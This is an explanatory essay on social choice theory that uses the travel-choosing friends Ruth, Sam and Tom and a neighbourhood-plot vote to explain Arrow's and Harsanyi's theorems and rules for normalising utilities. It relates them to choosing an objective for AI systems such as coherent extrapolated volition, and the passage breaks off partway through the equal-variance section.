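# Combining many people's preferences into one objective: fixed rules and rules derived from human minds

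## The problem of combining preferences, and two ways to approach it

Preference aggregation is the task of combining several people's preferences into one ranking or objective to act on. A group needs to do this when its members disagree but must make a single choice. Social choice theory, a field shared by economists, political scientists and philosophers, studies procedures for this, from elections to formulas a planner might use to compare policies. Broadly, there are two ways to arrive at a procedure. Someone can choose it in advance, or try to work out which one the people themselves would settle on if they knew more and had thought for longer.

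Three friends, Ruth, Sam and Tom, will spend one holiday together in Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff. Ruth likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Sam's order is Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff, and Tom's is Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok. Voting on each pair of cities produces no overall winner. Ruth and Tom put Cardiff ahead of Bangkok, Ruth and Sam put Bangkok ahead of Amsterdam, and Sam and Tom put Amsterdam ahead of Cardiff. Whichever city they choose, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with a cycle of this kind.

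The rankings leave out how much each friend cares. Ruth may dread Amsterdam, while Sam may barely prefer his first choice to his second. An obvious remedy is to put a number on how much each person wants each city, then add up the numbers for each city. Whether that works depends on what the numbers mean.

### From preferences to a utility function

A preference, in decision theory, is a comparison in which a person finds one option more desirable than another, or finds the two equally desirable. Preferences form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if the person can compare any two options. They are transitive if, for example, someone who likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, also likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. Completeness is open to doubt when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia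 of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more literate people with two more people who live to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is that a person who violates it will make a series of swaps and then pay to get back what they started with.

Anyone who ranks a finite list of options in this way has a *utility function*, a set of numbers in which a higher number marks a more preferred option. If we know only the ranking, the numbers are *ordinal*, which means that only their order matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 900 describe the same person equally well. Averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless because renumbering the options can change which average is higher. For example, an even gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even gamble between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If we renumber the 5 as 10, the ranking of the options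 stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5, which is higher than the first.

Decision theorists measure the strength of a preference by asking about gambles. Suppose Ruth can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that sends her to Cardiff, her best city, with probability *p* and otherwise to Amsterdam, her worst. She takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and Bangkok when it is close to 0. At some value in between, say 3/4, she does not mind which she gets. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok then gets 3/4, the lottery's average value: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

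In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the conditions under which this method works for every gamble at once. The person's preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive, and they must meet two further axioms:

- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if the person likes B at least as much as A, then swapping A for B inside a larger lottery, with everything else in it left alone, never makes that lottery worse.

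The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* over outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the chance of outcome $O_k$. Utilities of this sort are *cardinal*: the relative sizes of the gaps between them mean something, as well as the order.

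Real people's preferences satisfy the theorem's assumptions only roughly. The best-known exception is the Allais paradox. In one version, a ticket is drawn at random from a hundred. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars on every ticket to a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. If the 2,400 dollars is removed from those 66 tickets in both options, the choice is between 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets and 2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the 2,500. Independence rules out this switch because both options lost the same thing, so no utility function over the sums of money reproduces both choices.

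*What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post on an AI safety forum, separates two claims that are often confused. One is that a utility function is a useful model of what a person prefers now. The other is that the person's values would converge on some utility function, given enough time and resources for reflection. Someone could reject the first claim because of the Allais paradox and other findings in behavioural economics, and still accept the second. A procedure that adds up people's present utilities depends on the first claim being roughly true. One commenter on the post suggests treating an inconsistent person as a small group of agents and combining their preferences as one would combine those of several people, which would make aggregation a problem even for a single person.

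### Why "add the utilities" is not yet an instruction

Ruth's numbers for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally well 1, 4 and 5. Bangkok is three quarters of the way up in both sets, so both predict the same choice from Ruth in every gamble. The second set is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1. In general, if *u* represents a person's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures, so utility has no natural zero or unit.

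This is harmless for one person but not for three. Suppose Sam is indifferent between Amsterdam and a 50/50 chance of getting his best or worst city, and Tom feels the same way about Cardiff.

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Ruth, rescaled | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Sam | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Tom | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Total with Ruth's original numbers** | 1.5 | **1.75** | 1.5 |
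| **Total with Ruth's rescaled numbers** | 2.5 | 5 | **5.5** |

With Ruth's original numbers the friends go to Bangkok, and with her rescaled numbers they go to Cardiff. If we instead keep Ruth's original numbers and multiply Tom's by four, they go to Amsterdam, though nobody's preferences differ between the three cases.

Only the stretching causes trouble. Adding 1 to each of Ruth's numbers adds 1 to every city's total, which doesn't change their order, at least when the same people are counted whichever option wins. Multiplying her numbers by 4 makes each of her gains and losses four times as large relative to everyone else's.

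To choose between the scales, the friends need an *interpersonal comparison*, which is a judgment that one person gains more from something than another person loses. Preferences alone do not provide this judgment, because two people can rank every city and every gamble the same way even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other would find it only the least bad option. Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose impossibility theorem shaped the modern field, thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, held that people make such comparisons quite often and cannot avoid them if they want to make moral decisions responsibly.

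Different procedures need different comparisons between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains in detail. Adding utilities requires comparing *units*, such as whether Ruth gains more from going to Cardiff instead of Amsterdam than Tom loses. Ranking the options by how the worst-off person fares requires comparing *levels*, such as whether Ruth is worse off in Amsterdam than Tom is in Bangkok. Someone might feel able to make one kind of comparison but not the other.

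### Social welfare functions, the Pareto condition and weights

A *social welfare function* is a rule that takes everyone's preferences or utilities and returns one ranking, or one objective, for the group. Arrow's version takes only rankings. He wanted a rule that someone could choose before learning what people prefer, so it had to work for any rankings they might have. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to utilities, with an explicit statement of which comparisons between people are meaningful.

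Nearly everyone who writes about such rules requires them to meet the *Pareto condition*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. If someone suggests Dunkirk and all three friends like it less than Bangkok, a rule that ranks Dunkirk above Bangkok violates the condition. The condition is hard to object to, but it does little to settle disagreements. The friends disagree about every pair of their original three cities, so the condition alone allows any ranking of them.

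Many rules take the form of a weighted sum. The group's utility for an option *x* is

$$W(x) = w_1 u_1(x) + w_2 u_2(x) + \dots + w_n u_n(x),$$

where the *weight* $w_i$ is the factor that multiplies person *i*'s utility before it joins the total. (Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under conditions which Coulhon and Mongin (1989) restate, the group's utility must be a weighted sum plus a constant.) Weight and scale do the same work here. Giving Ruth a weight of 4 and multiplying her utilities by 4 have exactly the same effect on the outcome. "Everyone gets a weight of one" therefore sounds like equal treatment but has no definite content until a *normalisation*, a convention for putting different people's utilities on one scale, fixes the numbers. The table's original rows already follow one such convention, since each friend's worst city gets 0 and best city gets 1.

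### Fixed rules, derived rules and mixtures

A *fixed rule* is a social welfare function that a designer chooses before consulting anyone's preferences. One example is to scale each person's utilities to range from 0 to 1, add them, and choose the option with the highest total. Under this rule, the friends go to Bangkok. The designer could just as well have chosen a rule that ranks each option by the utility of the person worst off under it. With the same numbers, and assuming that 0 is equally bad for all three friends, that rule produces a three-way tie because every city is somebody's last choice.

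A *derived rule* is a way of combining preferences that the designer infers from idealised models of the people concerned, or lets those idealised people choose. *Extrapolation*, the idealising step, means working out what a person would want with more knowledge, more time to think and better self-understanding. Suppose the friends hand the booking to a travel agent who knows them very well. The agent works out how Ruth, Sam and Tom would each want to settle a disagreement like this one if they understood the cities and each other better and had more time to think, and then settles it that way instead of applying a ready-made formula. They might favour adding up utilities, taking turns over several years, or letting whoever dreads a city most strike it off the list. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 plan for a superintelligent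 AI. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes CEV as having the AI act on the views people would hold if they were as smart as the AI.

The two approaches can end in the same formula, such as "scale each person's preferences to the same range, then add them." The rule is fixed if a designer writes that formula into the system, and derived if the system reaches it through a procedure for finding out what reflective people would choose.

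The two approaches can also be mixed, because extrapolating people's preferences and deriving the rule are separate decisions. Harsanyi wanted welfare economics and ethics to define a person's utility by *informed* preferences, those the person would have after making full use of all the relevant information. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, though medicine A is the best treatment and B would do nothing for him. His informed preference is for A, so A gets the higher utility. Adding up such utilities by a formula chosen beforehand applies a fixed rule to extrapolated preferences. An agent could also do the reverse, combining people's current wishes by whatever rule those people would endorse on reflection.

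### Who counts, what they want, and how to combine it

Phrases like "what the group wants" conflate three questions, which Baum calls standing, measurement and aggregation. He argues that designers have to answer all three at the outset.

*Standing* is the question of whose preferences count. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from the people inside it, which gives standing to the occupants but not to the people who have to live with the extra pollution. Children are a harder case. Elections exclude them, although about a quarter of humanity is under fifteen. There is also a question of which of a person's preferences should count. Harsanyi would exclude some from the group's total, such as a person's wishes about remote parts of the universe that never affect that person's life.

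*Measurement* is the question of how to find out what those people want. A drug addict may decide after careful reflection that he would be better off without the habit but seldom manage to resist it, so what he buys conflicts with his considered judgment. Harsanyi sides with the judgment, at least where the man seems serious about quitting. But he concedes that anyone working out another person's informed preferences has to rely on their own best information about the facts, so two well-meaning observers can attribute different informed preferences to the same man.

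*Aggregation* is the question of how to combine the results, and answering it precisely requires first settling standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice points out that theorists define an aggregation rule for a particular set of people, so majority rule among two people is a different mathematical object from majority rule among three. For example, two people who disagree over a pair of options always tie, which cannot happen when three people all vote.

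Better measurement does not settle how to combine preferences either. Ruth, Sam and Tom could learn everything about the three cities, think for a year, and still have the rankings they started with. A fixed rule would break the deadlock with a formula that the friends had no part in choosing. A derived rule would also require information about how each friend would want to settle a disagreement that remains after reflection. If their answers differed, the same problem would arise again.

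## What the theorems of Arrow and Harsanyi settle

Two theorems from the 1950s limit what a rule for combining preferences can do, whether it is a rule a designer picks or one that idealised people would pick. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions if it takes only people's rankings as input. John Harsanyi started from preferences over gambles and proved that, under different conditions, the group's objective must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

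### Arrow's theorem

The now-standard version of Arrow's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, places five conditions on a social welfare function that takes in rankings:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives an answer whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- *Social ordering*: the answer is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
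- *Nondictatorship*: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

With at least two people and at least three options, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting on pairs, the method that Ruth, Sam and Tom tried, fails only the second condition.

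| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| Sam | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Cardiff |
| Tom | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Bangkok |

Cardiff beats Bangkok, which beats Amsterdam, which beats Cardiff. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. When there is a cycle, whoever sets the order of voting decides the outcome. If the friends first choose between Amsterdam and Bangkok and then put the winner up against Cardiff, they go to Cardiff. If they start with Bangkok and Cardiff, they go to Amsterdam, and if they start with Amsterdam and Cardiff, they go to Bangkok.

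A points system named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, avoids the cycle. Each friend gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third, so each city gets three points. Now suppose Sam comes to like Bangkok a little less and ranks it between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Nobody has changed how they rank Amsterdam against Cardiff, but Amsterdam now leads Cardiff by four points to three, which violates independence.

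Whether this is a defect is debatable. The political scientist Gerry Mackie used the American presidential election of 2000 to argue that the condition excludes too much. It prevents the public's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush from depending on what people thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right, but also on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. The main argument for the condition is that under Borda's method, voters can help their favourite by dishonestly putting its closest rival last.

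### Why rankings are too little to go on

When the friends compare Amsterdam with Cardiff, a rule that satisfies independence can use only the fact that Sam and Tom prefer Amsterdam and Ruth prefers Cardiff. The rule can't consider whether Ruth would be miserable in Amsterdam or only slightly bored. Borda's method uses the third city's place in each friend's ranking, which gives a hint of how strong the preference is, but independence forbids using that information.

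Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences, and Hammond calls this avoidance of interpersonal comparisons Arrow's crucial assumption. If a rule may use such comparisons, Arrow's conditions no longer conflict. When all three friends' utilities are on one common scale, adding them up always gives a ranking, respects unanimity, makes nobody a dictator, and compares two cities using only the utilities for those two. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility still holds if a rule uses everyone's cardinal utilities, which measure strength of preference, but different people's scales cannot be compared.

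Eckersley suggests in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems may escape Arrow's theorem because two of its constraints may not apply to them, the ban on comparing utility between people and the need to give people no reason to misreport what they want. The first reason is sound if someone can supply the comparisons. The second is weaker because strategic voting played no part in Arrow's own presentation.

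Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply if people's preferences have enough structure. Suppose the friends are choosing how many nights to stay. Ruth wants three, Tom five and Sam seven, and each likes a stay less the further it is from their favourite length. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such people never produces a cycle, and that the middle person's favourite wins. There is some evidence that discussion can push a group's preferences towards this pattern. If extrapolation did the same, idealised people could settle matters by majority vote without ever agreeing on what is best.

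A derived rule might also avoid Arrow's theorem by handling only one set of preferences, the set that particular people would arrive at on reflection. The theorem covers rules that must work for any preferences people might have, and its independence condition constrains how a rule's answers for different sets of preferences relate to one another. The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson took a similar single-profile approach to social welfare, which Arrow's theorem does not limit.

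Related theorems from 1976 apply to a single set of preferences, but they need a stronger condition called neutrality, which requires the group to treat two pairs of options alike whenever the pattern of preferences over them is the same. Neutrality is easy to reject. Suppose one transfer takes money from a rich man to feed a poor one, and another takes money from a poor man to buy a rich one another car. Both can produce the same pattern, with one person for and one against, but few people would judge them alike.

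### Kalai and Schmeidler, and whether their result damages CEV

In 1977 Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler extended Arrow's result to cardinal preferences, proving a conjecture of Samuelson's. The rules they studied use each person's preferences over gambles, so a utility function and a stretched copy of it count as the same input. They added a continuity condition, so tiny changes in people's preferences cannot make the group's preferences jump. They also used a cardinal version of independence, under which the group's preferences over some of the options depend only on its members' preferences over those options.

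The fixed rule the friends tried first, which scales everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 and adds them, fails this last condition. With all three cities available, Bangkok wins with 1.75 points to 1.5 for each of the others. Suppose the airline cancels all flights to Amsterdam, which was not going to win. Bangkok is now Ruth's worst option, so it drops from 0.75 to 0 on her scale. Cardiff is now Tom's best, so it rises from 0.5 to 1 on his. Sam's numbers stay the same. Cardiff now beats Bangkok by 2 points to 1, although nobody's preferences have changed.

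*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Arrow's theorem might be one of the strongest objections to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and that measuring the strength of people's preferences would not solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied by asking what would go wrong if one simply added up everyone's utility functions, and why he should care.

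Commenters pointed out that the theorem doesn't cover simple addition if everyone's utility function already has a scale. The danger then is a "utility monster", someone whose numbers are so large that nobody else's affect the result. If the designer normalises the numbers instead, the sum violates cardinal independence, as it did when the flights were cancelled. One commenter also doubted the continuity condition, because it depends on a particular and questionable definition of when two people's preferences are close.

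Yudkowsky answered that theorems of this kind often depend on an axiom about irrelevant alternatives, and that the axiom a sensible arrangement violates often has little moral appeal. He imagined an auction in which every party has the same budget and can pay to cause or prevent outcomes. An outcome that never happens can still matter, because someone may have spent money to prevent it. If that outcome became impossible, they could spend the money on something else.

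This is a good reason not to treat independence as a moral requirement, but it leaves the practical difficulty that the result depends on the list of options. An agent could normalise once, over every outcome that might be possible, and keep those scales when an option disappeared. But whoever drew up the original list would still have influenced the choice.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The most popular comment on the 2013 post was that Harsanyi's theorem seemed more relevant to CEV than Arrow's. Harsanyi assumed that each individual's preferences over gambles, and the group's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. He also assumed a Pareto condition, that if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. In the stronger version now in common use, the group must also prefer one gamble to another if at least one member prefers it and nobody prefers the other. With this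 stronger condition, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, for some set of positive weights.

None of the premises involves adding utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana is worth 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. On the group's scale, two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts 0. The example uses two gambles on a fair coin.

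| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Ann: apple, Bob: strawberry | Ann: coconut, Bob: coconut |
| Gamble 2 | Ann: apple, Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut, Bob: strawberry |

Both gambles give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is indifferent too, because both give him an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The group must therefore be indifferent, and since it also maximises expected utility, the two gambles must have the same average value for it. Two coconuts are worth 0 to the group, so, with $W$ for the group's utility,

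$$W(\text{apple, strawberry}) = W(\text{apple, coconut}) + W(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

The remaining step connects each term on the right to one person's utility. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent too, so the group must be indifferent. Giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut is therefore worth *aw*, where *w* is the group's value for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. By the same reasoning, the other term is *sv*, where *v* is the group's value for giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut. The total is *aw* + *sv*, a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

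This version of the proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can be paired with any fruit for Bob. Other proofs don't need that assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

Suppose, for example, that the group instead valued each outcome by the utility of whoever is worse off and maximised the average of that value. It would value an even chance of two bananas or two coconuts at 1/2. It would value a coin toss that gives one person a banana and the other a coconut at 0, although Ann and Bob are indifferent between the two gambles. If we improve the second gamble slightly for both of them, they both prefer it, but the group still chooses the first. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, another forum post, concludes that an AI with any objective other than a weighted sum may make a choice that is worse for everyone. A commenter objected that someone who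 dislikes a theorem's conclusion can always look for a premise to reject.

### What the theorem leaves open about the weights

In the fruit example, two bananas are worth 1 to the group, so *w* + *v* = 1. The proof fixes nothing else about the weights. They could be 0.5 each, or 0.99 for Ann and 0.01 for Bob. Changing the weights was enough to send the three friends to any of their three cities, and Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with all three results.

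Harsanyi's paper, as quoted in Benchcapon (2018), defines a person's weight as the value of the group's utility when that person's utility is 1 and everyone else's is 0. Calculating the weights this way requires already knowing what the group prefers, so a designer who is still deciding what the group should prefer cannot get them from the theorem.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This principle applies only if we can compare the two people's levels. Harsanyi gave a separate account of how people make such comparisons, and designers can also set the scale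 by convention.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that, even with the weights settled, the sum of utilities may not measure anything we care about. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function describes which gambles a person would take, and it need not rise in proportion to how well the person's life goes. Suppose well-being comes in measurable units, and each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Giving Ann and Bob five units each produces the same total well-being as giving one of them ten and the other none, but the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. A group that maximises the sum of utilities would therefore prefer the equal split, so its objective is not total well-being.

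Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that Harsanyi needs a further premise, that utility is a straight-line function of well-being. The premise implies that keeping a moderate amount of well-being is as good for a person as gambling it all on double or nothing, which many people would doubt. Even without the premise, they argue, the theorem shows that the more cautious people should be about risks to their own well-being, the more priority the group should give to whoever is worse off.

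Greaves offers a different reply, arguing that before decision theory "twice as much well-being" had no definite meaning, much as "twice the size" could refer to a box's height or its volume. If so, Harsanyi proposed one reasonable way to make the utilitarians' idea precise, rather than confusing utility with some other quantity they already had in mind. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), economists who would have rejected utilitarianism anyway tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further.

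The objection matters less for an agent whose job is to act on people's preferences than it does for utilitarians, because the agent's objective need not measure welfare. But the objection does mean that an increase in the total does not prove that people are better off overall.

### The fair coin

Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi's premise that social preferences should follow expected utility theory. In his 1967 example, a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people. It can give the good to the first person outright, or toss a fair coin. If the government thinks it equally good for either person to have the good, expected utility theory requires it to be indifferent between these policies, since the coin only mixes two outcomes of equal value. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both people a chance.

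Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, derived rules for a group that agrees with Diamond. They kept the Pareto condition but replaced the group's independence axiom (from expected utility theory, and unrelated to Arrow's condition) with weaker requirements that favour randomising between competing claims. The resulting rules include products of people's expected utilities as well as sums. A simple example is $U_1 + U_2 + U_1U_2$. If the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other person, giving it to the first person scores 1. Tossing a coin for it gives each person an expected utility of 1/2 and scores 1.25.

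Harsanyi replied in 1975 that treating artificial lotteries as morally valuable leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call this argument cogent but reject its conclusion. One difficulty is that if the government applies the same rule after the coin favours the first person, it will again prefer tossing a coin to handing over the good, so it has to remember that it has already held a fair draw. And if the two people themselves mind being passed over without a draw, their utilities already reflect that, so the disagreement is about whether the group should value the draw for its own sake.

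A commenter on the post about CEV described a case in which the coin is harder to dismiss. One agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn it into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. A fair coin toss would improve both agents' prospects, but choosing either outcome for certain would leave one of them worse off than fighting. An AI that had to make neither worse off would need to prefer the coin toss to both certain outcomes, which an expected utility maximiser cannot do. Another participant suggested tossing the coin first and then building an AI to pursue the winning objective. The first commenter found this unsatisfying because the AI's own preferences would not include the fairness the agents had agreed on.

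### Unanimity that rests on conflicting beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. In *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) say this is reasonable for roulette but not for a horse race, and they emphasise that the theorem does not extend well to cases where people have their own probabilities.

For example, two men are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −3 and staying at home at 0. Each is 90% sure that he will win, so he expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 from fighting and prefers to fight. But one of them will lose, so their utilities from the duel will add up to −2 whoever wins. A group that gives both men equal weight should therefore prefer that they stay at home, whatever probability it assigns to each man winning.

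To agree with the two men, the group would have to weight each man's utility in each possible result by the probability he gave that result. It would then count the winner's utility nine times as heavily as the loser's, whoever won. A single weighted sum cannot do that, because its weights are the same whoever wins. Philippe Mongin proved a general version of this conflict in 1995. If people differ enough in both their beliefs and their utilities, a group cannot maximise expected utility with one set of probabilities and also respect every unanimous preference, unless it copies one member. Under the stronger Pareto condition, it cannot do both even by copying one member.

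Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, reached the opposite conclusion in 2017, that the weights should change. He considered a machine that acts over time for two people with different beliefs. He proved that to avoid any policy that both people, judging by their own beliefs, would want to replace, the machine must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that the person's beliefs gave to what it has since observed. Suppose Ruth and Sam start with equal weights, and Ruth thinks a wet week is 80% likely while Sam thinks it is 20% likely. If the week is wet, Ruth's wishes then count four times as much as Sam's. Both could accept this in advance, since each expects to be proved right. The drawback is that someone who is bad at forecasting loses influence over matters unrelated to forecasts.

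The alternative is to give less authority to agreements like the duellists'. Greaves reports an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say over their tastes, but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. On this view, the group should use the best available probabilities and respect unanimous preferences only when they don't depend on conflicting beliefs. A participant in the discussion of Harsanyi and CEV similarly suggested that an AI could estimate the probabilities better than anyone, and that the Pareto condition could apply to what people would want if they knew those estimates.

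Extrapolation would help if the two men's confidence came from ignorance. If they saw each other's records, they might agree on the odds and call off the duel, and Harsanyi's theorem would apply again. Another participant was less sure that the problem would go away, because people may have different priors (the probabilities they start from before seeing any evidence) and so could still disagree about the odds after seeing all the same evidence.

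## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets, so a designer who wants a fixed rule still has to choose a common scale for the utilities or a rule that works without one.

Suppose twenty-one neighbours have to choose between an orchard, a playground and a car park for a vacant plot. Ten like the orchard most and the playground least, and are indifferent between the car park and a coin toss between those two. The other eleven like the playground most and prefer the car park only slightly to the orchard. The lower rows of the table give each option's score under six rules, with the winner in bold.

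| | Orchard (X) | Playground (Y) | Car park (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of the ten | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Utility for each of the eleven | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Sum of raw numbers | 10 | **11** | 5.55 |
| Sum with equal ranges | 10 | **11** | 5.55 |
| Sum with equal variances | **24.5** | 23.9 | 13.4 |
| Equal budgets, all spent on first choices | 10 | **11** | 0 |
| Product of gains | 0 | 0 | **5 × 10⁻¹⁸** |
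| Utility of the worst-off person | 0 | 0 | **0.05** |

### Adding the numbers as they stand

The simplest rule takes everyone's utilities as given and adds them:

$$W(x) = \sum_i u_i(x).$$

If the numbers already measure everyone's wishes in the same unit, adding them up has considerable advantages. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, and strong wishes count for more than weak ones.

The main objection is the utility monster. Suppose one of the ten neighbours has utilities of 100 for the orchard, 50 for the car park and 0 for the playground. The orchard then beats the playground by 109 to 11. Even if the other nine switched to the playground, the orchard would still win by 100 to 20. Nothing this neighbour chooses, even between gambles, could show whether they care a hundred times as much as anyone else or just use a smaller unit.

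The rule also rewards exaggeration. Aziz (2019) points out in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that if a planner divides goods by maximising the raw total, whoever reports the highest utility for every item gets all of them. A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* compared the incentive to become a utility monster with the incentive to stuff ballot boxes.

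A standard scale stops this, but people can want one for different reasons. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) distinguishes three. Someone might believe that the gap between best and worst really is the same size for everybody. Someone else might accept that the gaps differ, but think it unfair for one person's intense preferences to dominate. Or there may be no fact about whose gap is bigger, in which case the group needs some scale on which to reach a fair agreement. A designer who gives the fairness reason knowingly ignores real differences. For example, a parent whose child has nowhere else to play may have more at stake than a neighbour who likes apples, and a standard scale hides that difference.

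### Equal range

Equal range is the rule the three friends tried first, with everyone's utilities scaled from 0 to 1 and then added:

$$\hat u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}, \qquad W(x) = \sum_i \hat u_i(x).$$

This turns the monster's 100, 50 and 0 back into 1, 0.5 and 0, and the playground wins by 11 to 10.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave the rule its usual name and proved that it is the only one that satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's conditions. They mainly weakened independence of irrelevant alternatives, to let the group respond to how intense its members' preferences are.

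Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by a simpler route. They imagine a planner who moves a small amount of probability from Ruth's worst option to her best, and ask how much the planner would have to move from Sam's best option to his worst to make up for it. The answer is an exchange rate between Ruth and Sam. Besides the Pareto condition, they put three requirements on these rates:

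- *Separability*: the rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. This prevents the planner from giving Ruth extra weight because her tastes are unusual in the group.
- *Invariance*: the rate stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, those that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the rest. If people's preferences can vary widely enough, this prevents the planner from giving Ruth less weight for having bad taste.
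- *Anonymity*: the planner treats everyone alike.

Together these make every exchange rate equal to 1, which is equal range. Börgers and Choo offer the result as a description of how some planners behave and don't argue that they should. Their proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't cover the neighbours.

Equal range is flawed because it sets a person's scale by two options and ignores all the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with Sophie, who is unsure which moral theory is true, so theories take the place of people. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion happy lives down to ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Under equal range, the lie is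 as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so even at 1% the absolutist theory outweighs utilitarianism and Sophie must tell the truth. In a group, the same advantage would go to anyone who sorts every option into just "fine" and "unacceptable".

People can also pretend to have extreme preferences. In *Comparing Utilities*, Abram Demski thinks the best strategy under equal range is to report 1 for everything above some threshold and 0 for everything below it. If the ten neighbours report 1 for the car park, its total rises to 10.55, just short of the playground's 11. If the eleven had valued the car park at 0.1 instead of 0.05, it would have won. Demski adds that where lying is impossible, people have a reason to change themselves so that they really have extreme preferences.

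Near-indifference causes a further problem. Suppose one of the eleven loses almost all interest in the plot, compared with everything else in their life, but still likes the playground best by a small margin. They count in full, and the playground wins. If that slight preference disappears, they count for nothing, and the orchard and playground tie. Börgers and Choo note this discontinuity in the rule.

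### Equal variance

A scale that takes every option into account divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far the utilities typically lie from their average:

$$\hat u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x)}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_x \big(u_i(x) - \bar u_i\big)^2,$$

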